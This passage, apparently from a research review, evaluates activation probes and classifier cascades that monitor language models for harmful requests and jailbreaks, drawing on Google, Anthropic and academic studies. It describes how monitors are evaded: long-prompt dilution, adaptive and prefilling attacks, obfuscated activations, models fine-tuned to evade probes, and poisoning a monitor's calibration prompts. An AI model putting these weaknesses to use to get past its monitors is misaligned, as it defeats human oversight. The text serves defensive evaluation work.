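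Maximum pooling has the opposite weakness, because false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. The rolling window avoids most of these false alarms because a single high-scoring token usually isn't enough to trigger one. But a stray token with 100 times the usual importance would dominate its window and raise the score to 5.4.

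Anthropic's researchers had met the dilution problem earlier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a mean-pooled probe for bioweapons requests did worse than the smallest text classifier they tried. They replaced the mean with a moving average,

*E*(*j*) = ½ *s*(*j*) + ½ *E*(*j* − 1)

and took its highest value. Half of the average comes from the current token, so this rule behaves much like maximum pooling. In the example above, the stray token would lift it to 2.5 and set off a false alarm.

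### Long prompts

Kramár and colleagues made long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or inside a huge body of code. The table shows the results for these attacks and for the other unfamiliar inputs. "Missed" is the share of attacks that scored below the threshold, and "flagged" is the share of benign inputs that scored above it. The last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text, for comparison.

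| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long benign flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn benign flagged | Published jailbreaks missed | Automated red-teaming missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Maximum, applied to a probe trained with attention | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
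| Rolling window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The mean-pooled linear probe missed 99.1% of long attacks and the attention probe missed 87.9%, while the rolling-window probe that the researchers selected for further work missed 3.0%. These differences would have been hard to predict from short attacks, on which the same three probes missed 13.7%, 10.0% and 8.6%. The researchers also compared probe designs on public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source. Attention pooling had the highest median AUROC there, so a developer who relied on that test would have picked a probe that misses most long attacks.

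The long-attack test probably used only 231 attacks. The list of datasets gives 1,718, but the percentages for these three probes correspond exactly to 229, 203 and 7 misses out of 231. Even with so few attacks, the gap between the designs is far too large to be chance, but the selected probe's true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 6%.

Two versions of pure maximum pooling caught every long attack but also flagged 44% and 82% of benign long prompts. A third version flagged 7.8%. Much of this false flagging comes from setting the threshold on short prompts, where the highest of a few hundred token scores is lower than the highest of 900,000 in a long prompt.

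Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations of prompts with up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the training hardware, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. The resulting attention probe did about as well on long prompts as the rolling-window probe. A company like Google could presumably afford this for a single probe, which is cheap to train, but the cost becomes a serious obstacle when researchers want to compare thousands of designs, as Kramár and colleagues did with AlphaEvolve. In this Google system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve's best probe missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of benign long prompts. However, the search used some long prompts to score candidates, so this result is weaker evidence that a design can generalise from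 short prompts alone.

### Conversations, jailbreaks and automated attacks

The rolling-window probe missed 26% of the attacks that build up over several turns. The moving-average probe missed only 5%, but it flagged three quarters of the benign conversations about security. The training set contained so few multi-turn attacks that none of the probes had much chance to learn how these attacks differ from benign security conversations.

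Published jailbreaks were easier to detect. The researchers applied known tricks, such as appending an adversarial suffix, to their short attacks. The selected probe missed 2.4% of the modified attacks, the same rate as the attention probe, while the mean-pooled linear probe missed 70%.

The probes did worst against automated red-teaming. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a story containing the request, and the selected probe missed 42% of these, only slightly fewer than the mean-pooled linear probe. To check that the rewritten attacks were still harmful, another model compared Gemini's reply with the reply that a version without safety training gave to the original request.

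The attacker wrote each story in one go, although Kramár and colleagues call this set adaptive. They had tried giving the attacker feedback over ten rounds, including whether its last attempt had got past the monitor, but this worked no better than repeating the first attempt ten times. Using AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions raised the single-attempt success rate from 20% to 26%. A more capable attacker might make better use of feedback.

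In the paper's main results, one rolling-window variant had a weighted test error of 2.50%, worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.21%, yet the paper describes this variant as better than all of the prompted language models. That description nearly fits an earlier version of the metric, which gave a missed attack a weight of 1 instead of 5. Under those weights, two rolling-window probes had errors of 0.87% and 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The researchers report that they changed the weights because the old ones led to extremely high miss rates. Whether the probes match a language model therefore depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted, but the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

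### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade combines the cheap monitor with the expensive one. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, *t*₀ and *t*₁:

- If the probe's score is below *t*₀, the prompt passes.
- If the score is above *t*₁, the system flags the prompt.
- If the score is in between, a language model reads the prompt and decides.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts that went to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving in cost, because the error bars overlap and the researchers found the best operating point by sweeping over the test data.

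An attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless falls below *t*₀ and never reaches the language model, so the cascade misses it even if the language model would easily have caught it. If 20% of attacks score below *t*₀, even a perfect language model can't raise the cascade's recall above 80%. This is an inference from the design, because Kramár and colleagues don't report what share of attacks score below *t*₀. In the invented example, mean pooling gives the long prompt with the harmful passage a score of −0.999 and an entirely harmless one −1. Any *t*₀ low enough to send the harmful prompt to the language model would also send nearly every other long prompt.

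Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that, on a fixed test set, screening with a probe in their two-stage system could even improve on the strongest classifier used alone, because the probe removed more of that classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections. They also warn that this improvement may not hold against an attacker, who only needs to find inputs that the first stage reliably passes. A cascade therefore works well for inputs that make a probe uncertain, but poorly for unfamiliar inputs on which a linear probe's score is both wrong and extreme.

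### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system's probe reads the reply as well as the prompt, and can stop a reply partway through. Reading the reply helps against attackers who scatter a harmful question across a long piece of code and ask the model to reassemble it, because the reassembled question appears in the reply.

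The probe is linear, but its input is the activations of every layer joined into one long list. During training, the researchers average its logits over 16 consecutive tokens to get a smoothed value *z*(*t*), for the same reason that Google uses a window. They then weight the loss at each position by

*e*^*z*(*t*) / Σ *e*^*z*(*u*)

where the sum runs over all positions *u*. The weighting solves a problem with the labels, which apply only to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may open with a perfectly innocent paragraph, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless. Suppose that an exchange has just two positions, with *z* = −3 and *z* = 3. The first gets 0.25% of the weight and the second 99.75%. If the exchange is harmful, the probe pays almost nothing for its low score on the innocent opening. If the exchange is harmless, nearly the whole penalty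 falls on the false alarm.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people who hadn't contributed to the training data tried to get weapons information out of a model. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against a small text classifier and slightly more than against a larger one made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. The researchers cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't cover the extreme lengths at which Google's simpler probes failed.

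Averaging the probe's logit with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. This seems to be because the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. Suppose two classifiers each miss 100 of 7,000 attacks. The second adds nothing if they miss the same 100, but if their misses are independent, only one or two attacks would get past both. On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other.

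This is a good reason to use both kinds of monitor, with two reservations. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the test data, though equal weights did nearly as well. They also don't report which defences the red-teamers were attacking. If these were text classifiers, the red-teamers would have found weaknesses that text classifiers share, and the probe would look more independent of the text classifier than if they had attacked the two together.

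In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends those above a threshold to the Haiku classifier. The decision then depends on

0.55 · (probe logit) + 0.45 · (classifier logit)

From December 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on live traffic in a shadow deployment, which records decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds only about 1% to the computation required.

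Unlike the Gemini tests, this evaluation included people attacking the complete system for money. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. No attack worked on all eight. An earlier cascade without a probe had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues conclude that the new system is the most robust they have tested, but the counts are too small to show this. At the earlier cascade's rate, the expected number in 198,000 attempts would be 1.7, with a nearly 50% chance of finding one or none. There is much better evidence that adding the probe cut the computation needed about eightfold without making the system noticeably easier to break.

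### What happens when the model changes

An updated model produces unfamiliar activations even if users' prompts stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models, changed the models in twelve ways, and tested the old probes on the new activations. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

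The damage varied greatly between probes. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, while probes trained to separate unsafe requests from similar safe ones had one in only 8%. Retraining a probe on the new activations recovered most of the loss, so the information was still in the activations but had moved to a different direction.

Recall could fall much further than AUROC. For the probes that detect harmful prompts, AUROC fell by a median of 0.024, while recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

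*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports a similar effect on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training the model to refuse more requests lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by 8 to 10 points. Probes that represent each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference activations lost much less, with an average loss of 0.1 to 1.2 points on a 7-billion-parameter model.

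These studies measure ranking, or recall at a newly set threshold, but a deployed monitor keeps its old threshold until somebody changes it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. In the worst case, going from the base version of Mistral 7B to its instruction-tuned version, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006.

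A shift in the scores can produce this. If benign scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of benign inputs. If every score, harmful and benign, rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags 15% of benign inputs, while AUROC stays the same. In Shire and Kim's data, changes in the mean and spread of benign scores together accounted for most of the change in false alarms.

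Thresholds can also become too lenient. When the researchers replaced version 0.1 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model with version 0.2, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC changed by only 0.004. This happened in one of 18 comparisons. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten others and stayed within a factor of two in the remaining seven.

Most of the damage occurred in comparisons that started from a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions. In the first phase of the study, false alarms at least doubled after the update in eight of nine such comparisons. In the second phase, which mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions, six of nine thresholds held. Updates of the second kind are closer to what chat product developers do, so the 15% figure is probably not typical for them. But the two phases also used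 different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

The repair needs no new labels. The operator runs 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and moves the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. In the first phase, this returned the false positive rate almost exactly to its target. Recall doesn't necessarily return to its old level, and the stored prompts become a target for attackers. The threshold sits near the tenth-highest of the 1,000 scores, so when Shire and Kim replaced ten of the stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, it rose so far that the monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

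Another way to repair a stale probe is to map the new model's activations back to where the old model would have put them, which requires only unlabelled prompts. In Duan's tests, this repaired every stale probe, by a standard based on AUROC. In Shire and Kim's tests, one common way of fitting the map left the false positive rate more than 50% off target in every case, so an operator who realigns a probe still has to check its threshold.

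Both studies used open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and neither tested a deployed monitor. Google and Anthropic could refit their probes for each new model. Anthropic's earlier experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, and its final probe uses the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither company reports how an old probe or threshold performed on a new model.

### What the developers don't disclose

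Google's paper doesn't disclose which probe design the company deployed in Gemini, the threshold it set, or what happens to a user whose prompt is flagged. The missing threshold matters because the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests in the tests. The cyber-attack prompts and the improved instructions for the automated attacker are also unpublished, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiment.

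Anthropic reports how often its system refuses real traffic, which is useful and rarely published. But the 0.05% figure covers all refusals, and the company doesn't report how many were justified. It also doesn't report how many harmful exchanges in that traffic went undetected, which would require labeling a large sample of the exchanges the system allowed. The red-teaming result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how many attacks the probe alone would have stopped, or how many never reached the second classifier. In the earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues withheld details of their largest model for commercial reasons and gave only illustrative costs for their probes.

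## Tests with jailbreaks and adaptive attackers

How well a monitor detects jailbreaks depends on whether its developer fitted it to the same jailbreaks and whether the attacker took the monitor into account. These two conditions can determine whether it catches nearly everything or nothing, but a single detection rate may not show them.

### Known, held-out and adaptive attacks

Many published jailbreaks are fixed templates into which anyone can insert a harmful request. Researchers test monitors against these templates in two ways, and a third kind of test uses an attacker who targets the monitor itself.

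- Known templates. The training data include jailbreaks of the same kind as the test. A good score shows that the monitor recognises attacks its developer has already collected. This is worth having, since many attackers simply copy published prompts.
- Held-out templates. The developer keeps some kinds of jailbreak out of the training data and tests on those. A good score shows that the monitor has learned something the new attacks share with the old ones, but an attacker may be able to remove whatever that is.
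- Adaptive attackers. The attacker knows about the monitor and looks for prompts that get past it. A good score shows that this attacker, with this much knowledge and effort, found few. A better attacker may find more.

The 200 test prompts in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) come from the same collection as the jailbreaks in its training dataset. The meaning of a held-out result depends on what the developer held out. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) reports that its detector usually did almost as well on harmful goals that were absent from its calibration data, but testing on new goals doesn't show whether a detector can handle new ways of disguising them.

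*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) points out that an attack can be optimised without being adaptive, and vice versa, though the two are easily confused. A computer search for effective jailbreaks is adaptive only if it also uses the monitor, or a stand-in for it, to choose prompts.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tests several monitors on the same 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, and reports the share of attacks they blocked.

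| Monitor | Plain requests | One fixed adversarial suffix | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The filter would look perfect in a test that used only that suffix. The probe's 89% is also less impressive because the probe flagged 26% of the benchmark's own harmless prompts, even though its threshold was set to flag about 1% of general instructions.

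### Telling a failed attack from a caught one

Suppose a model would refuse 80 of 100 jailbreaks without a probe, and the probe flags exactly those 80. The probe has an 80% detection rate but stops none of the 20 jailbreaks that get past the model.

When the same researchers moved from Vicuna to Llama-2, which refuses far more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 adaptive attacks, up from none. But without a monitor, the attack had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests. The researchers therefore count the 48 as cases where the search ran out of budget, not as successes for the probe.

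They found the same thing when they ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. On Llama-2, the probe blocked 514 of them, but attack success with the probe correlated at 0.965 with attack success without it. A much simpler statistic computed from the prompt's text blocked only 295, but its correlation was 0.52, so it stopped many more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

A tester can avoid this mistake by first running every attack with no monitor. But few attacks may succeed against a well-trained model, which leaves few to count. Without a defense, the attack on Llama-2 succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests.

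### Response-time probing

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026), published in June, builds this separation into its study design. In November, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported. The figures are therefore not evidence that the method works, but the design addresses several problems that most jailbreak tests do not.

The study is mainly about prefilling attacks, which supply the opening words of the model's reply. Mitra proposes checking for harm after the reply has begun. The model generates five tokens, and a linear probe scores the average of their activations at one layer. If the score exceeds 0.5, the software stops the reply and substitutes a refusal.

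Mitra suspected that defences which look only at the prompt fail because prefilling the opening words of a response moves activations into a region that these defences treat as harmless. If so, the amount of the activation outside that region should shrink when the opening is added. Mitra measured this amount with and without the opening on two models, using 1,000 combinations of request and opening for each. The paper originally reported that it shrank on Llama but grew on Mistral, which would have ruled out the explanation for Mistral. Those results are among the unsupported ones, but the test is worth copying because it could contradict the researcher's own hypothesis.

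The check can also give the wrong answer if it compares each activation with the average harmless one. Suppose that harmless activations fill the plane of the first two of three coordinates, and that their average is (1, 0, 0). The activation (0, 1, 0) lies in that plane, but its cosine similarity to the average is zero.

Mitra also makes a general argument, which the note exempts because it doesn't depend on the experiments. A defence that intervenes only when the activation at one layer leaves a benign region must miss any attack whose activation stays inside that region. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show that an attacker can produce such an activation. It also applies to the response-time probe, since every probe lets some region of activations through.

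### Held-out templates and the choice of layer

To find out whether the probe had learned anything beyond the wording of its training templates, Mitra wrote 20 new openings that shared no meaningful words with the 15 in training. Half kept the same eager tone, and the rest were casual, formal, military or machine-like. The test then had three safeguards:

- A template counted only if it worked at least a quarter of the time on at least one undefended model.
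- The main measure was the share of harmful replies that the probe flagged, which leaves out attacks that failed by themselves.
- In some of the experiments, Mitra put the same openings on harmless requests. A probe that flags these too is reacting to the opening and not to the harm.

In the first version of a related test, the judge that labelled replies as harmful read only the first five tokens, the same ones the probe read. This was a flaw because both could respond to a phrase like "Sure, here's how", whatever came next. Mitra repeated the test with a judge that read 30 tokens.

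The paper originally reported that probes on the first two layers mostly failed on the new openings, although they had separated the training examples almost perfectly. Some deeper probes did better, but at least one did not. We can no longer rely on this pattern, but there is good reason to expect something like it. After one layer, an activation still mostly reflects individual words, so if the training attacks share a few phrases, a probe can reach an AUROC near 1 from those phrases alone.

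Choosing the layer with the highest in-distribution AUROC can therefore mislead. When a dozen layers score between 0.99 and 1, the top layer may rank first because of noise, and the score can't show whether a layer encodes the attack's wording or its purpose. It makes more sense to choose the layer by its performance on held-out templates. The final test then needs a third set of templates, because the second was used to choose the layer.

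*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* provides better evidence of the danger of using early layers. Its early-layer probe separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, but separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866, so it was largely detecting topic or source.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, chose a layer by its effect on behaviour. They took runs in which a model had obeyed a prompt injection, and replaced the last prompt token's activation at one layer with the average from runs in which it had resisted. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, this made little difference up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it made the model resist about 90% of the time. A probe detected the attacks with at least 80% accuracy from the first layer on, but early-layer detectors got worse when simple spelling changes disguised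 the attack. Of the layers tested, the one with the most influence on behaviour also gave the best detection.

This is a more principled way to choose a layer than comparing AUROCs, but the main experiments used one artificial customer-service scenario. On two more varied public benchmarks, the replacement worked only about 12% of the time, and its success rate still peaked in the late layers.

### Comparing several layers at once

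The JBShield detector computes one score for toxic content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are high. It fits the jailbreak score separately to each family of attacks, which assumes the operator knows which family to expect. Its developers tested it against an attack adapted to it, and reported that the attack had a 0% success rate on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tried a better adaptive attack on the same model, and it succeeded 46% of the time on average.

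They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV):

1. Find the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Earlier research had linked this direction to whether a model refuses.
2. For each new prompt, compute the cosine similarity between this direction and the activation at several layers and token positions. The result is a "fingerprint" of 15 numbers.
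3. Measure the fingerprint's Mahalanobis distance from those of ordinary prompts, harmless and harmful, and flag the prompt if it is too far away.

As an invented example with two layers, suppose that on ordinary prompts, similarity has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 at each layer, with a correlation of 0.95 between the layers. A prompt with 0.4 at both layers has a distance of 1.0, while a prompt with 0.4 at one layer and 0 at the other has a distance of 6.3. Each of the second prompt's values is only one standard deviation from the mean, so a detector that checked either layer alone would miss that prompt.

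Using 15 numbers instead of thousands also makes the covariance much easier to estimate, since a few hundred prompts are plenty.

RTV needs no jailbreaks for calibration, and it had an AUROC of 0.99 against the attack that broke JBShield. Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying the fingerprints of that same attack, so this isn't quite a held-out result. In the more informative adaptive test, their best attack with full knowledge of RTV succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They suggest that an attack has to weaken the refusal signal to work, but that weakening it distorts the fingerprint.

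That is a plausible reason for RTV to last longer than JBShield did, but the evidence is narrow. Derya and Sunar consider only attacks that append an optimised suffix, so their results may not apply to jailbreaks written in fluent prose. The 7% success rate is also hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold. RTV's designers ran the adaptive attack themselves, as JBShield's designers had.

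### Following activations during the reply

RTV checks the prompt, whereas *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows the activations while the model writes its reply. The paper found that jailbreak prompts often look harmless when the reply begins, but the activations then drift towards those of openly malicious instructions. This happened almost at once in Vicuna but took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2.

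TrajGuard fits one Gaussian to the activations of 8,000 benign instructions and another to those of 10,000 malicious ones, at each of eight layers. For every new token it computes

*r* = *D*²(benign) − *D*²(malicious)

where each *D* is a Mahalanobis distance, so *r* rises as the activation moves towards the malicious group. The software smooths *r* over recent tokens and averages it across layers. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and the model itself judges whether the text so far is safe. A verdict of "safe" resets the score.

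Although its formula uses distances, this score is closer to an ordinary probe than to RTV. If the two Gaussians had the same covariance, the squared terms would cancel and *r* would be a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus an offset, like a linear probe's logit. The score measures which group an activation is nearer to, so an activation far from both can still get a low score.

Liu and colleagues tested 12 published kinds of jailbreak on four models. The table shows the average share that succeeded.

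| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 57% | 75% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20% | 21% | 26% | 24% |
| Qwen3Guard | 7% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| TrajGuard | 2% | 4% | 10% | 5% |

The paper reports a 95% defence rate for TrajGuard, but this counts attacks that would have failed anyway, and about 35% of the attacks failed with no defence at all. For attacks written in cipher, TrajGuard reduced the success rate from 29% to about 14%, so it stopped roughly half of those that would have worked. This is still an improvement on Llama Guard 3, which stopped none of them.

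This is largely a held-out test because Liu and colleagues fitted the Gaussians without jailbreaks, although they did use jailbreak activations to choose the eight layers. They also tried replacing the judge with a version of Qwen3Guard fine-tuned on other examples of two of the hardest attacks, cipher prompts and nested fictional scenarios. The success rate of the cipher attacks fell to about 7%. Since the new judge had trained on the same kinds of attack, this result doesn't show that it would do better on a kind that nobody has collected.

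TrajGuard's activation score would not be usable alone. TrajGuard raised the false positive rate on harmless prompts by 18.4 percentage points without the judge and by 1.0 with it. On XSTest, it called the judge about once for every two safe prompts. Calling the judge every 40 tokens, with no activation score, gave the same false positive rate but delayed each reply by about 750 milliseconds instead of 190. That comparison doesn't include attack success, so it shows that using activations saves time, but not that it catches anything the judge would miss.

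Liu and colleagues did not test TrajGuard against an adaptive attacker with full access to the system, and they call such an attacker an open challenge. TrajGuard's results are therefore not comparable with RTV's 7%.

### Activation monitors and text classifiers under attack

The 2024 workshop paper *Activation Monitoring* claimed that activation monitors withstand adversarial pressure better than text classifiers, whatever access the attacker has. It also reported that the two kinds of monitor make uncorrelated errors.

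The later evidence doesn't support the first claim as a general rule. On Vicuna, the adaptive attack in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* succeeded 73% of the time against the middle-layer probe and 3% against the guard model, compared with 74% against no defence. But the guard model's advantage depended on the attack too. A second kind of adaptive attack, with about a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model, 21% against the probe and 22% against no defence. The paper stresses that four in five attempts still failed against the guard model, but nearly as many failed with no defence. (The attacks on the safeguards may have benefited from extra search, so the guard model could be somewhat better than this suggests.)

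TrajGuard's lead over text classifiers is weak evidence in the other direction, because the classifiers were given only the prompt, while TrajGuard tracked the reply and could query a language model. Even so, Qwen3Guard came close on average and did slightly better on Mistral. Results for a single type of monitor also vary with the kind of attack. The probe Google selected for Gemini did far worse on attacks rewritten by a language model than on published jailbreaks.

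The claim about uncorrelated errors has held up better on fixed sets of attacks, including Anthropic's, than against attackers who can work on the combined system. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* combined six safeguards, including two probes. The combination should have let through 47% of requests, judging by how many got past all six when each was attacked separately, but an attack on the combined system succeeded on 57%. Adding the guard model reduced this to 2%, but the full system then refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% that separate tests of its parts had suggested.

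### The limits of adaptive tests

No activation monitor has been shown to be secure against every attacker. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports that attacks can defeat both probes and detectors of unfamiliar activations. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) notes that models can also learn to evade some monitors through fine-tuning.

Many of these tests assume an attacker who can run the model and the monitor freely. That is realistic for open models, but outsiders can't inspect the activations of Gemini or Claude and have to learn from what gets blocked. A probe that would fail against someone with full access could therefore still be useful in a closed product. Its usefulness there depends on how much an attacker can learn from repeated attempts, which is why long tests against a complete system are valuable.

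Even those tests show only what their participants could find. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) reports that paid red-teamers found no jailbreak that worked on every target question against Anthropic's earlier two-stage system. Experts outside the bounty programme later found such jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak is a useful measure. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that worked on all the target questions against an older Anthropic system, after an average of 27 hours each by their own account. They found one against its replacement, a single classifier that read prompts and replies together, after 100 hours. One success is too few for a precise comparison, but an operator can compare hours of work with an attacker's likely patience, which isn't possible with a detection rate on a fixed list of jailbreaks.

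## Experiments with steering on prompts it was not fitted to

A monitor that fails on an unfamiliar input gives a misleading score, while failed steering makes the model behave in a way its developer did not intend. A plain steering vector also acts on every prompt, including those unrelated to its purpose, so its own test set can reveal only some of its failures.

### Effects that vary from prompt to prompt

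Early steering papers mostly reported average effects on prompts from the same dataset used to fit the vector. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues were the first to analyse the effect prompt by prompt. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as short-sightedness and sycophancy. For each trait, they fitted a difference-of-means vector to 40% of the questions and tested it on a separate 50%, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

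They measured how strongly the model prefers the answer that shows the trait:

preference = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(other answer)

They steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the resulting preferences. Its slope is the prompt's steerability. With a slope of 2, raising the strength from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of the trait answer over the other answer by e², or about 7. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

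The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of them were negative. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that, across 36 of the datasets, steering Llama-2-7B-Chat had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test prompts. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. These prompts were all in-distribution, since each vector's test questions came from the same dataset as its fitting data.

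This figure counts only the direction of the change. A prompt whose preference falls from 4 to 3.9 counts as reversed, although the probability of the trait answer drops only from 98.2% to 98.0%. A vector with no systematic effect would also be expected to reverse 50% of prompts, so the worst datasets are better described as unsteerable than as reversed. When a third of prompts are reversed, the average effect can still be respectable, so reporting only the mean would hide how much the effects vary. If the effects follow a bell curve, their standard deviation in this case is about 2.3 times their mean.

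Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the answer format. They had balanced the fitting data so that the trait answer was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No where the answers took that form. The vectors still worked better when the trait answer was one particular letter or word, and which one depended on the dataset. The usual correction for a model's bias toward the letter A doesn't help, because it adjusts the bias and not how much steering changes it. On many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained. This answer-format bias may not matter for open-ended replies, which have no answer letters, but other incidental features of a prompt could have a similar effect.

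### Changed instructions

Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, either in the system message (the developer's standing instructions) or in the user's message. They applied vectors they had fitted with different instructions or with no instructions.

Traits that were easy to steer under the original instructions mostly stayed easy to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The average effect was weaker, especially for Qwen. The old vector may transfer badly, or the new instructions may leave less room for any vector to work. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers divided the old vector's steerability by that of a vector fitted under the new instructions.

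This ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. The correlation between the ratio and the difference in behaviour was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but it is inconvenient because developers mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

The test is also mild, because only the instructions changed while the questions and answer format stayed the same. Longer contexts can have a stronger effect. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a conversation about chakras reversed the effect of a steering direction.

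### Why one vector does not suit every prompt

Braun looked for features of the fitting data that predict which traits will steer reliably. Each pair of fitting prompts gives a difference between two activations, and the steering vector *s* is the average of these differences. Two measures predicted a larger average effect and fewer reversals across the 36 datasets:

- Agreement in direction, which is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and *s*.
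- Separation along *s*, which is the distance between the average activations with and without the trait, divided by the typical spread of each group in that direction.

A simplified example shows why disagreement matters. Suppose the right push along one coordinate is +3 for two prompts and −3 for another. The average is +1, so the first two prompts get one-third of the push they need and the last is pushed in the wrong direction.

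To measure how much the individual differences cancel out, Braun divided their average length by the length of *s*. The ratio is 1 if all the differences are identical, and 3 in the example. It averaged about 2 in the most steerable datasets and more than 4 in the least steerable ones.

If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, the average cosine similarity is 1 divided by this ratio, and Braun found that the lengths do cluster fairly tightly. So even for the most steerable traits, a typical difference points about 60° away from the steering vector, and *s* accounts for only a quarter of the differences' average squared length. For the least steerable traits, the angle is more than 75° and the share is about 6% or less. Some of the remainder is unrelated to the trait, because each difference also includes the change from one answer letter to the other. That change should cancel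 out in the average because the letters are balanced.

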